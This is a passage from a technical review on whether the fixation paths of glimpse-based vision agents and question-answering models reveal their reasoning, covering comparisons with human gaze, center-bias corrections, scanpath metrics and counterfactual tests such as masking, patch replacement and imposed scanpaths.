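Differences in gaze sometimes seem to explain differences in answers. In *Explaining Disagreement in Visual Question Answering Using Eye Tracking*, Hindennach, Shi and Bulling (2024) describe two people who were asked "What is the profession of the man on the right?" about the same photograph. One looked at a white collar and answered "priest", while the other looked at a drum and answered "drummer". The researchers inspected 702 cases in which three people had given three different answers. In 45 of these, a visible difference in gaze explained valid but different answers. Many of the other disagreements came from spelling, synonyms or personal judgment.

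They also found that some people looked at different parts of an image but gave the same answer, while others looked at the same part but worded their answers differently, such as "talk" and "speak". Comparing two scanpaths therefore does not establish whether the viewers reasoned alike.

### Agents trained for different goals

Researchers can choose an artificial agent's goal, which they can't do with certainty for a person. Murlidaran and colleagues used this to investigate what people are trying to do when they look at a scene without instructions. In their agent, a vision-language model sees an image that is sharp at the points the agent has fixated and increasingly blurred elsewhere. The model describes the scene after each fixation, and a separate network chooses where to look next. The network is rewarded for making the description more similar to the one the model gives for the fully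 sharp image.

To match the blur to human vision, the researchers had 20 people describe 277 images after two or four fixations. They adjusted the blur until the model, following the same fixations, described the scenes as accurately as the people did. They then trained the agent on 24,000 images and compared its first four fixations with those of 50 people who freely viewed 147 other images for two seconds each.

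Like the human viewers, the agent often looked at people, text and objects that someone was holding or looking at, even though it had never received data on human fixations. Versions that learned to identify the smallest object or classify the scene looked less at people, text and objects that mattered to the scene. These agents had the same kind of vision but different rewards, so their goals must have caused the difference in where they looked.

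A change in what an agent can see at a distance can change its fixations even when its goal stays the same, which makes it harder to infer goals from fixations. When the researchers kept the original goal but made the blur much weaker or much stronger, the agent looked less at text and objects.

In the other version, they kept the blur but rewarded the agent for reducing the model's uncertainty about its description, regardless of whether the description was accurate. This agent's fixations still matched people's at least as well as the original agent's did. The two goals are related, since a better view usually makes a description both more accurate and more certain, but the scanpaths alone couldn't show which goal an agent had learned.

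Murlidaran and colleagues conclude that human fixations during free viewing may result from trying to understand the scene. This conclusion is itself a reverse inference, based on comparing only a few candidate goals. It also doesn't explain why people looked at other people more often than the agent did, or why they preferred faces whereas the agent preferred bodies. When the researchers added a second goal, identifying a person's age, emotion and gender, the agent looked at people about as often as humans do, but still looked less at faces.

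### Agents given another agent's scanpath

Hassler and colleagues' agent, FoAViS, allows a different test because researchers can supply its fixations. The agent makes four fixations, the first always at the center of the image. Each later fixation earns a reward equal to how much it reduces the agent's prediction error, which is more specific than a single reward for the final answer.

Hassler and colleagues trained the model to classify images and to segment them, which means assigning every pixel to a category such as sky or road. They did not test question answering, so their results concern how a task and a dataset influence fixations, not how a question does.

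Maps of all the fixations on a dataset showed that influence clearly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs that usually show one main object, fixations formed a ring around the center. Agents trained for segmentation looked further out but seldom at the top or bottom, where there is often only sky or ground. They avoided these areas most on ADE20K, one of the two segmentation datasets. A fixation map therefore reflects both the agent's task and how photographers tend to arrange their pictures, and the map alone doesn't separate the two.

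Hassler and colleagues then tested how much the choice of fixations mattered by comparing agents that had learned their own fixation policy with agents trained on random fixations. They gave both kinds of agent scanpaths from several sources. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with four glimpses.

| Source of the fixations in the test | Agent trained on random fixations | Agent trained with its own policy |
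| --- | --- | --- |
| Random locations | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| A fixed triangle, the same on every image | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| Policy learned for segmentation on ADE20K | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| Policy learned for segmentation on COCO-Stuff | 64.9% | 65.5% |
| Policy learned for classification on ImageNet | 66.3% | 68.5% |

The learned classification policy gave the best results for both kinds of agent, so its fixations reached more useful parts of the image. But its scanpaths helped the agent trained with that policy more, raising accuracy by 5.2 points over random fixations, compared with 2.6 points for the agent trained on random fixations. Hassler and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with its own policy learns from more informative glimpses and becomes better at combining them. The usefulness of a scanpath therefore depends partly on the network that processes it, which someone inspecting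 the fixations can't see.

The triangle, which ignores the content of the image, also produced half of that 2.6-point gain, so some of the benefit may come just from spreading the fixations out. For segmentation, agents trained on random fixations did no better with learned scanpaths than with fixed patterns.

The agent also got much of its accuracy from its first fixation, which it didn't choose. After that fixation at the center, the agent with its own policy was already right 58.8% of the time, because each glimpse covers the surroundings at low resolution. The three fixations it chose added about 10 percentage points. On many images, its scanpath therefore records what it did after it had enough information to answer.

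### What five features of a scanpath can distinguish

Researchers can read at least five features directly from a scanpath: the first fixation, the order of the fixations, revisits, coverage and stopping time. Shi Chen and colleagues' dataset includes the question "Is the vase the same color as the scarf?" One agent might find both objects and compare them. Another might look only at the vase and answer "no" because that was usually the right answer in training. A third might answer from the wording of the question, regardless of where it looks.

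**First fixation.** Designers often set the first location, so the earliest evidence of strategy is the first fixation the agent chooses. If it goes straight to the scarf, the agent probably detected something like a scarf in its peripheral view. But it might have gone there whatever the question, because scarves are bright or usually lie near the center. Asking a second question about the same image helps separate these explanations. Shi Chen and colleagues compared people's fixations under different questions on 299 images. The fixation maps for two questions had a correlation of 0.68 in the first second, 0.54 in the second and 0.44 in the third, so early fixations depended less on the question than later ones.

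The order of fixations can distinguish an agent that works through the steps of a question from one that goes directly to the last object. In the same recordings, people began near the center and then looked mainly at objects needed for the early steps. In the last second, those who answered correctly moved on to objects needed for the later steps, while the gaze of those who answered incorrectly became less accurate. Three neural networks with several rounds of soft attention did not follow the steps. One of them, a stacked attention network, already emphasized the objects for the fourth step in its first round. Order can't explain why an agent seems to skip a step, because the agent may have completed it using its peripheral view or avoided it with a shortcut.

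An agent that looks from a vase to a scarf and back seems to be comparing them. It might also have forgotten the vase's color, or its policy might tend to turn back. Hassler and colleagues found that their agents' most common change of direction between two moves was a complete reversal. They attribute this mainly to the edges of the image, since an agent that has made a long move to one side has little room to continue. A reversal does not necessarily return the agent to the same spot, and these agents learned to avoid places they had just fixated, although their reward did not penalize returning. To interpret a revisit, one needs to know how often the agent makes them when there is nothing to compare.

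Coverage, the share of an image that the fixations reach, can separate a broad survey from a close inspection of one object. Hassler and colleagues' classification agents made shorter moves than their segmentation agents once they had left the center. Raw totals can be misleading, though. Fačevicová and colleagues describe two people doing the same task with Repin's painting. One spent 8.3 seconds on the visitor, 5.4 on the other people and 4.3 on the background, while the other spent 2.2, 1.4 and 1.0 seconds. Both divided their time almost identically, at about 47%, 30% and 23%, but at different paces. Coverage also depends on the width of the glimpse, because an agent with a wide view needs fewer fixations to cover the same scene.

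**Stopping time** is informative about strategy only if the agent decides when to stop. FoAViS always took four glimpses in these tests, and the people in Shi Chen and colleagues' experiment always had three seconds, which helps explain why those people made as many fixations before incorrect answers as before correct ones. When an agent can stop freely, an early stop suggests that it was ready to answer, whether it relied on evidence or on a shortcut.

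Coverage and stopping time can together rule out a strategy. If a strict glimpse agent without a peripheral view stops after seeing only the vase, it cannot have compared the two colors, even if its answer is correct. If the agent looked at both objects, it may have compared them or used a learned shortcut. To find out which, researchers have to change what the glimpses contain and see whether the answer changes.

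## Does human-like gaze show a sound strategy?

Researchers usually judge an agent's fixations by comparing them with human gaze. They have no list of the fixations a sound strategy should produce, but people answer most questions about photographs correctly, and researchers can record where they look. A match is supposed to show that an agent gathered the evidence a person would have, and a mismatch that it relied on something else. Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *EVA* that a human-like scanpath also makes an agent easier to trust, because users can relate its decision to a sequence of glimpses they understand.

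*VisFIS* (2022) identifies a gap in this reasoning. An explanation of a model's answer is *plausible* if it agrees with what people consider important, and *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached the answer. Agreement with people is evidence of human-like reasoning only if the explanation is also faithful. The scanpath of a strict glimpse agent accurately records which pixels the agent received, but not how it used them.

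### Sharpened regions and attention maps

Das and colleagues created VQA-HAT, the first collection of human attention maps for visual question answering. It contains maps of the regions people sharpened in blurred photographs, covering almost 60,000 question-photograph pairs.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of the sharpening task, which they describe in a longer version of the paper. In the first, people had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too early. When asked how many players were visible, someone might sharpen two players, answer "2" and miss a third. In the second, people also saw the correct answer and had to sharpen just enough of the image for someone else to answer. The third added the original photograph. The second version produced the most useful maps, so they used it for the dataset. Its maps show which regions people thought were enough to support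 an answer they already knew, which may differ from where they would look while searching for the answer.

To compare a model's attention map with a person's, Das and colleagues divided both into 14 × 14 cells, ranked the cells from most to least attended, and calculated the rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of cells, 196, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the ranks of cell *i* in the two maps. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −1. Both models used soft attention. One was a stacked attention network, and the other was a hierarchical co-attention network, which produces three maps. For comparison, the researchers included a saliency model, which predicts where people look when viewing an image freely and does not use the question.

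| Map compared with the human maps | All test images | Only images where people did not favor the center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.000 | not given |
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Hierarchical co-attention network | 0.246 to 0.264 | 0.048 to 0.114 |
| Saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Fixed map of the image center | 0.458 | does not apply |
| Another person | 0.623 | not given |

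Das and colleagues concluded that the question-answering models of the time did not seem to look at the same regions as people. The saliency model, which had no access to the question, agreed with people almost twice as well as those models did, and so did a fixed map that favored the center of every image. When the researchers kept only the human maps that did not favor the center, the question-answering models agreed with people slightly better than the saliency model did, though still weakly.

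### Gaze on the question and the image

Participants in VQA-HAT used a mouse, whereas *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) used an eye tracker and also recorded how people read the question. Its 49 participants read each question and then viewed the image, taking as long as they liked over both. The dataset has recordings from three people for each of 3,990 questions. Gaze maps from different people had an average rank correlation of 0.769, compared with 0.612 between the gaze maps and VQA-HAT's mouse-based maps.

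Sood and colleagues compared the recordings with five models that placed first or second in yearly competitions between 2017 and 2020. These models are now outdated, but how their accuracy related to human gaze is still informative.

| Model | Accuracy | Similarity to human gaze on the image | Similarity to human gaze on the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCAN, grid version | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 |
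| MCAN, region version | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

The most accurate model had the least human-like attention on the image. Averages like these can hide a relationship within each model, so the researchers also tested whether each model was more likely to answer a question correctly when its attention was more human-like. This was true of all five models for attention to the words of the question, but of only three for attention to the image: the grid version of MCAN, Pythia and BAN.

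Sood and colleagues concluded that making models read questions more like people would improve their accuracy. That may be right, but the result is a correlation. Simple questions, for example, might be both easier to answer and less open to unusual ways of reading. Human-like reading also doesn't show that a model used the image, because a model that answers from a language prior still has to pick out the important words, such as "color" and "banana".

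*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison with a newer model, extracting attention maps from a Gemma model while it searched images for a target. On average, the maps correlated at 0.63 with the fixations of people doing the same search, but at only 0.07 with those of people viewing the images freely. The model's attention therefore depended on its goal, much as people's does.

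But a high correlation can also come from attention that hardly selects anything. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to describe photographs and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people. Two models produced text with an LSTM, an older type of network, and their correlation with human gaze was 81% to 89% of the correlation between one person's gaze and another's. For the two that used a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, the figure was 47% to 74%.

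The LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 parts of the image, whereas people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The models' attention also changed less between two tasks than people's did. Such models can still score well on similarity to human attention because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the weights. If every weight lies between 0.0050 and 0.0052 but the order is right, the correlation is as high as for a map with a sharp peak in the right place. Christian and colleagues add that an even map also covers the places people look at while they are still exploring.

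### Why the center scores well

*Center bias* is people's tendency to look earlier and more often near the center of an image, whatever it shows. Photographers usually put their subject there, and in most experiments people also sit facing the middle of the screen. In *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display*, Mairon and Ben-Shahar (2025) separated the center of the image from the center of the screen by showing 360 photographs at varying positions on a large display. Their 20 participants' first few fixations still tended toward the center of the photograph, wherever it appeared.

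*Weighting the factors affecting attention guidance during free viewing and visual search* suggests that starting near the center may be a good strategy for eyes that see sharply only in a small area. But this tendency is a problem when comparing scanpaths, because an agent that ignores the image's content can resemble people just by staying near the center.

Pan and colleagues measured the size of this problem in an earlier study, *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths*. They used 9,116 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for image classification in which the object usually fills the middle. Another group had already recorded people's gaze on enlarged versions of these photographs. Pan and colleagues compared scanpaths of 12 fixations using four common metrics:

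- Dynamic time warping matches up the fixations of two scanpaths in order, allowing one to linger while the other moves on, and adds up the distances between them. Lower is better.
- ScanMatch also aligns two scanpaths in order, but it can leave gaps, and it gives a score of 1 if they are identical.
- Normalized scanpath saliency turns fixations into a map and measures how far above the map's average the other scanpath's fixations fall, in standard deviations.
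- The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well such a map separates places that the other scanpath visited from places it did not. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

The table shows how three reference scanpaths scored against human gaze. The last column gives the center policy's score on a scale where 0 is the corner's score and 1 is a perfect match.

| Metric | Always in one corner | Always in the center | Human scanpath compared with itself | Center on the 0 to 1 scale |
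| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic time warping | 2,023.87 | 702.24 | 0.003 | 0.65 |
| ScanMatch | 0.013 | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.29 |
| Normalized scanpath saliency | −0.053 | 1.145 | 6.052 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.541 | 0.652 | 0.995 | 0.24 |

A policy that ignores the image and never moves its gaze gets almost two-thirds of the way to a perfect score on dynamic time warping. Many of the agents Pan and colleagues trained scored about as well.

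Like center bias, regularity can earn a model an undeserved score. Kümmerer and Bethge (2021), in *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction*, simulated viewers who looked at four objects in a fixed order but sometimes jumped to a random one. They compared these scanpaths with those of several models. A model that never jumped scored 7% to 8% higher on ScanMatch and a similar metric than the model that had generated the data. Each real scanpath has quirks that others lack, so a regular one can resemble all of them more than they resemble each other. They recommend giving a model the viewer's fixations so far and scoring how well it predicts the next one. With a suitable measure of probability, a wrong model cannot outscore the true one on average.

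### The Gaze Consistency Score

Pan and colleagues corrected for the center with a combined measure, the Gaze Consistency Score (GCS). It first puts each metric *M* on the scale from the table, and then subtracts the position of the center policy:

*s*(*M*) = (*M* − *M*_corner) / (*M*_human − *M*_corner)

GCS = ¼ Σ [*s*(*M*_agent) − *s*(*M*_center)] + 0.1 × *S*_move

The sum is over the four metrics. *S*_move measures how closely the agent's movements resemble people's in six respects, including total path length, average movement length and coverage. It is at most 1, so movement can add no more than 0.1. An exact copy of every human scanpath would score about 0.75. Two people never look at an image in exactly the same way, so another person's scanpaths would score lower.

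The researchers trained agents to classify the photographs and rewarded them only for correct answers. They varied the size of the sharp patch and the amount of blurred surround.

| Agent | What it saw at each step | Accuracy | GCS | Path length (people: 429.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate | A sharp patch 8 pixels wide | 65.31% | 0.006 | 329.8 |
| Most human-like | The same patch with a moderate blurred surround | 58.50% | 0.029 | 190.5 |

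Accuracy and GCS had a modest positive correlation across all the agents, but the agent with the most human-like scanpaths was almost 7 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

Both scores are tiny. The more human-like agent did worse than the center policy on dynamic time warping (835.5 compared with 702.24) and normalized scanpath saliency (0.401 compared with 1.145), and slightly better on AUC. The four corrected terms average about −0.03, so the score is above zero only because of the movement term. Even in movement, the agent only partly resembled people, since its path was less than half as long as theirs and shorter than that of the most accurate agent. Pan and colleagues also trained most of the agents from only one random starting point, so a difference of 0.023 could easily change if they repeated the training.

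For comparison, *EVA* reports scores of 0.039 and 0.068 on the same gaze data for two models that learned to predict human gaze from recordings. The low scores are therefore partly due to how hard it is to improve on the center with photographs like these.

*EVA* describes a newer agent of the same name that adjusts how widely it explores according to its recent errors. It learned only from correct labels, yet it scored 0.064 for human-likeness, with an accuracy of 79.77%. A variant with the same image-processing network, but without the mechanisms that regulate exploration and the flow of new information into memory, scored −0.023, with an accuracy of 69.99%. Another variant, built on a pretrained network, scored higher than EVA, at 0.080, but was less accurate, at 76.14%. Accuracy and human-likeness can therefore rise together or separately, depending on the design.

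Pan and colleagues also tested whether the order of fixations mattered by making trained agents visit their chosen locations in random order. EVA's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 71.3%, while a Recurrent Attention Model's fell only from 61.6% to 61.3%. Two of the four metrics give higher scores when the order of fixations is human-like, so the Recurrent Attention Model can score higher on them for something that hardly affects its answers.

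### A human-like scanpath with a shortcut

One of the questions in VQA-MHUG is "How ripe are the bananas?" People look at the bananas. One agent might look there too and answer "ripe" based on their color. Another might look at the same places but answer "ripe" because that was the usual answer in training. Comparing their scanpaths with human gaze would give both agents the same score.

The match is weak evidence here because both agents have a reason to fixate the bananas, which are the most prominent object and are named in the question. A match is more informative when the intended evidence is somewhere an agent with a shortcut would have no reason to look, such as a small date on a label at the edge of the picture.

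The soft-attention networks that Shi Chen and colleagues scored could attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly. They also sometimes answered correctly while attending to the wrong place, in some cases because the training data made one answer much more likely than the rest.

Human gaze does not always reflect a sound strategy either. For about a fifth of the questions in VQA-MHUG, most of the participants' answers did not match any answer the original dataset accepted. The gaze recordings for these questions are still part of the standard that models have to match, and a model trained to imitate human gaze would learn from them too.

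### An unfamiliar scanpath with a sound strategy

*GLIMPSE* (2025), which maps the image regions that a vision-language model's answer draws on, includes examples where the model answered correctly although its map differed from human attention. In one, people attended to the players, while the model relied on the surface and lines of the court. The lines can be good evidence of which sport the court is for. If the question is what the people are doing, they could be a shortcut that would fail when someone plays football on a tennis court. The mismatch with human gaze is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the model's strategy is sound.

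Human and artificial scanpaths often differ because people and agents differ in what they can see and remember. People move their eyes because they see sharply only in a small central area. Designers can make an agent's glimpse any size, and an agent with a wide glimpse may need fewer fixations. A wide glimpse can also affect how well the agent copes with new images. A person comparing two objects may look back and forth because they forget details, while a crop-and-zoom agent keeps its earlier crops and has less need to look again. Its scanpath would then lack the revisits that make a human comparison recognizable, even if it compared the objects carefully.

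People may also be unable to see the evidence. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people answer 960 two-choice questions from ten benchmarks and controlled the size of the image on the screen. On V\*, the benchmark of small details in large photographs, people answered only 60.6% correctly even when they read the question first and had unlimited time. Guessing would give 50%. The human accuracy published with the benchmark was 98.95%, measured under different conditions. On one V\* question, 13 of 14 vision-language models that combine image and text in a language model answered correctly, but at most two of the roughly five people in each condition did.

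Kang and colleagues suggest that some targets were too small to make out on a fixed-size screen where people could not zoom in. An agent that enlarges such a target and reads it correctly has a sound strategy, but these viewers' gaze is a poor standard for judging it.

The human standard depends on how the experiment is run. Across the ten benchmarks, people answered 81.0% of the questions correctly when they knew the question in advance and viewed the image at their own pace. When they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they answered 66.9% correctly. People generally can't move their eyes within 80 milliseconds, so they produce no scanpath for an agent to match, yet they still answer well above chance.

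## How can one test whether a fixation affected the answer?

Two agents can make the same human-like fixations and still base their answers on different things. To tell them apart, researchers change what an agent sees or where it looks, and check whether its answer changes.

### An invented example: cow or grass?

The agents and numbers in this example are invented. Each photograph shows one animal outdoors, and the question is always "Is the animal a cow?" In 95% of the training images, grass predicts the right answer, because cows stand on grass and other animals do not. In the other 5%, a cow stands somewhere else or another animal stands on grass.

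Agent A reads the animal and is right 95% of the time, whatever the background. Agent B answers "yes" if it sees grass and "no" if it doesn't, but random noise reverses its answer 5% of the time. On ordinary test images, which have the same mix of backgrounds as the training images, B is right if the background is a good guide and the noise stays out of it, or if the background misleads and the noise happens to reverse the error:

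0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

B therefore scores 90.5%, slightly below A. On conflict images, such as a cow on a beach or a horse in a meadow, B is right only when the noise reverses its answer, so it scores 5% while A still scores 95%.

Suppose that A fixates the animal first in 80% of images and B in 50%, since an animal is prominent even to an agent that doesn't need it. A researcher has one of these agents, doesn't know which, and considers both equally likely. On ten images, it fixates the animal first eight times. Each of those eight is 0.8/0.5 times as likely from A as from B, and each of the other two is 0.2/0.5 times as likely:

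(0.8 / 0.5)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.5)² = 42.9 × 0.16 ≈ 6.9

The fixations favor A by about 6.9 to 1. The researcher then shows the agent ten conflict images, and it answers two correctly. Each wrong answer is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely from B as from A, and each right answer is 19 times as likely from A. With eight wrong and two right, the ratio is

19⁸ / 19² = 19⁶ = 47,045,881

The answers alone favor B by about 47 million to 1, and the answers and fixations together still favor it by about 6.8 million to 1. The researcher would have learned almost nothing from ten ordinary images, since nine right answers out of ten favor B by only 1.2 to 1.

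Multiplying the ratios assumes that, for a given agent, the result on one image doesn't change the chances on another. If most of the conflict images showed the same white cow on the same beach, trouble with white coats alone could make Agent A wrong on all of them, and the true odds would be far lower. Combining the two ratios also assumes that an agent's fixations are independent of its answers.

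The calculation also compares only A and B. If eight of the ten conflict images showed cows away from grass and two showed other animals on grass, an agent that always answered "no" would also score two out of ten. A good set of conflict images therefore contains equal numbers of both kinds.

### What each test changes

Conflict images show which cue an answer followed, but not which fixation supplied it. Researchers use other tests for that.

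| Test | What the researcher changes | What a changed answer suggests | What else could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding the patch | Removes what the agent would see at a fixation | The answer depended on something in the patch | The blank area itself |
| Replacing the patch | Puts other content in its place | The answer depended on what the patch showed | A mismatch between the new content and the rest of the image |
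| Imposing a scanpath | Where the agent looks, or in what order | The answer depended on the route | Fixations unlike those in training |
| Using conflict images | Whether the shortcut and the intended evidence agree | The answer followed one cue and not the other | Traces of editing, or an unusual scene |

### Hiding the patch

*Saccader* (Elsayed, Kornblith and Le, 2019) contains an early version of this test. Its agent classifies ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide from square patches 77 pixels wide, which it can take from 361 locations. It classifies each patch separately and averages the results. A version with a more powerful classifier and sharper images got 75% of the photographs right from six patches, which together covered less than a third of the image.

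To check whether the patches mattered, Elsayed and colleagues blacked them out and ran a standard image classifier, ResNet-v2-50, on the altered images. Its accuracy fell further than when they blacked out patches chosen by other methods, such as random selection. They concluded that the patches were highly relevant to the classification.

This test hid the patches from a separate classifier, not from Saccader. The result shows that the patches contained information the classifier needed, which supports the claim that Saccader looked at good evidence, but it doesn't show how Saccader used that evidence. In the cow example, blacking out the animal would hurt a separate classifier that recognizes animals, even if the patches came from Agent B, which ignores their contents. To learn what an agent's answer depended on, researchers have to hide the patch from that agent.

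Researchers also have to decide when to hide part of the image. If they black it out before the agent starts, the agent may see the black area in its peripheral view and look somewhere else. If they let the agent choose its fixation first and then blank only the glimpse it receives, the scanpath up to that point stays the same.

Damage anywhere in an image might change the answer, so testing one region requires a comparison with others. *Evidence-RL* (2026) makes this comparison using a vision-language model, which represents each small piece of an image as a list of numbers. The researchers replaced the lists for one region with the average of the neighboring ones and measured how much less likely the model's answer became. They then did the same to several regions that did not contain the evidence. A region counts as evidence for the answer only if replacing it has a larger effect than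 replacing the others.

The test also works in reverse. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) blurred images and then restored only the relevant object, which took up about a tenth of the pixels. Across nine vision-language models, this raised the share of answers that followed the image rather than the model's prior expectation by 9.8 to 35.2 percentage points. Restoring an equal area elsewhere changed that share by −2.1 to +5.5 points, so the improvement came from the object and not just from having more sharp pixels.

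### Replacing the patch

Researchers can also replace the region the agent requested with a different one, called a *counterfactual crop*. Wang and colleagues took theirs from elsewhere in the same image and gave it the same shape as the original. Such a crop resembles the model's usual input more than noise or a blank rectangle does.

In the cow example, when the agent fixates the cow's head, a researcher could replace it with a horse's head from another photograph. Agent A should switch from "yes" to "no", while Agent B should still answer "yes" because the grass is still there. As a control, the researcher could substitute a different cow's head. If Agent A's answer changes then too, it may be reacting to the substitution itself. Replacing the patch is more informative than hiding it because the researcher can predict which answer the agent will switch to.

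The substitute patch must not also contain evidence for the answer. A random patch from a close-up of a cow will probably show part of the cow too, so the answer could stay the same even if the agent used the original patch.

Replacing crops also has effects that are harder to interpret when an agent can request more of them. When Wang and colleagues replaced every crop, some of the models output text saying that the crop didn't match their request, then requested more, often until they had used up their turns. The fall in accuracy therefore included the effect of this reaction as well as that of the lost evidence. To separate the two, the researchers made the models answer once they reached the turn limit. Accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

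Requesting a crop can also affect the answer, for example by making a model more confident in what it already expected. Wang and colleagues control for this with a measure called Visual Evidence Gain, which compares the real crop with a substitute after the same request.

### Imposing another scanpath

In the third test, the researcher chooses the fixations. If Agent B has to follow Agent A's scanpath, it will still base its answer on the grass wherever grass is visible. If both agents have to look only at the animal, with no peripheral view, only Agent B loses the cue it relies on.

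A model can score lower on an imposed scanpath even when the new fixations reach equally good evidence, because a network can specialize in the glimpses its own policy provides, as Hassler and colleagues' transferred scanpaths showed. Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *CanViT* by training a model on about a billion random glimpses of varying location and zoom. The model never learned a scanpath of its own, so they could impose many different ones without retraining it.

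One experiment separated the order of the glimpses from their content by showing a model the same areas in two opposite orders. One scanpath began with the whole scene and moved on to ever smaller areas, and the other went in reverse. By the 21st glimpse, the model had received the same set of views either way, but its best accuracy was higher when it started with the whole scene, both for classifying images and for labeling their pixels. How the model processes each glimpse depends on the earlier ones, so the effect of a fixation depends partly on when it happens.

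In another test, the model repeatedly received the same low-resolution view of the whole scene. Its accuracy rose at first and then declined, although the repeats added no new information. An extra fixation can therefore change an answer just by giving the network another round of processing. To measure the contribution of what the model sees in a new fixation, researchers should compare that fixation with a repeat of an earlier one as well as with stopping sooner.

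Researchers can impose fixations on a vision-language model by choosing its crops. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), a model called Qwen3-VL-8B answered questions about the attributes of objects, with the following results:

| Crop the model received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 70.4% |
| Random | 71.4% |
| Center of the image | 68.7% |
| The one the method ranked highest | 85.2% |
| The one the method ranked lowest | 67.8% |

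Enlarging an arbitrary region hardly helped, so the benefit depended on which region was enlarged. On questions about the relative position of objects, however, accuracy was 80.3% with the region the method chose but only 72.4% with a tight crop around the correct objects, because the tight crop removed surroundings that such questions require. A drop in accuracy on an imposed crop can therefore result from what the crop leaves out.

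### When the test image is unnatural

All four tests can produce inputs unlike anything in the agent's training. For example, a network that has never seen a black square in a meadow may respond to one unpredictably. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this breaks a basic assumption of machine learning, that a model's test inputs resemble its training inputs. Retraining the network on images with hidden parts makes such inputs familiar, but the retrained network may learn to use the pattern of hidden areas as a clue to the answer.

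A mask can also reveal what it hides, since one that follows a cow's outline exactly still shows the animal's shape. For this reason, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) leaves filled masks out of its main tests, which use altered images to check whether vision-language models report what is shown. It lists two answers for each image, the correct one and the one a biased model would give. An error counts as evidence of the suspected shortcut only if it matches the biased answer, which helps when a question has many possible answers.

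Tests that seem equivalent can give different results because they change different parts of the image. *Evidence-Aligned Multimodal On-Policy Self-Distillation for Fine-Grained Visual Understanding* (2026) compares cropping an image to the evidence with masking only the evidence. Each alteration changed the model's predictions for some words of its response more than for others. The median difference between how the two sets of changes were spread over the words was 42% to 44%, where 0% means identical and 100% means no overlap. Cropping highlights the evidence but also removes the background, so it can't show the effect of the evidence alone.

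Conflict images have the same problem when researchers make them by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. The ImageNet-9 dataset solves it with two kinds of composite, one with a background from another image of the same class and one with a background from an image of a random class. Both contain traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them mainly reflects the mismatch between object and background. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports that DINOv2, a widely used vision network, had an accuracy of 98.1% on the original images, 93.1% with same-class backgrounds and 87.1% with random ones. Mismatched backgrounds therefore account for only about 6 of the 11 points lost between the original images and those with random backgrounds.

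### Is hard attention interpretable by construction?

Some researchers argue that glimpse agents need less testing of this kind because their design already shows which parts of the image they used. Elsayed and colleagues write that hard attention "provides interpretability by design". Pan and colleagues present their agent EVA as a step toward models that are "inspectable by construction", and describe scanpaths as an "auditable record" of the evidence a model requested.

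If pixels never enter the network that answers, they can affect the answer only through whatever chose the fixations. Experiments with a dataset called Waterbirds show that this guarantee can matter a great deal. In 95% of its training images, the background matches the type of bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Researchers then measure accuracy on the hardest combinations, such as a waterbird on land.

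Aniraj and colleagues report results for two networks that received a perfect outline of each bird. One removed the background before processing the image and scored 97.2% on the hardest group. The other processed the whole image first, then discarded the parts outside the outline, and scored 84.0%. By then, information about the background had spread into the parts it kept. Both networks kept the same regions, so a picture of those regions would not have shown the difference. Malinowski and colleagues' question-answering system also processed the whole image before discarding parts of it.

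Even when the selection comes first, the record of fixations is incomplete in three ways.

When an agent like that of Madan and colleagues fixates on the cow's head, it also sees the blurred grass around the head. The periphery can also determine where the agent looks without leaving any trace in the scanpath. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that the part of Saccader that selects patches has access to the entire image, so its choices are, in effect, still difficult to interpret, even though the classifier sees only the patches.

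Jethani and colleagues describe a similar omission in medicine. For patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts their risk of dying. An explanation that lists only the scan leaves out the test that made it relevant. In experiments with artificial data, three methods that learned to select the important inputs included the one that played the blood test's role only 24% to 62% of the time.

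An agent's answer comes from its memory of all its glimpses, so the scanpath doesn't show which of them affected the answer. If the first glimpse shows grass and the next four show a cow, the first may still have determined the answer. Replacing one glimpse at a time can miss a dependence. If two glimpses show the cow's head, replacing either one may not change the answer, because the other still supplies the evidence. Researchers then have to replace both.

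The agent's memory can also contain guesses about places it never looked at. Berreby and colleagues trained their model to reconstruct a description of the whole scene from partial views. Given a view of a meadow, such a model could fill in a cow because the two usually appeared together in training.

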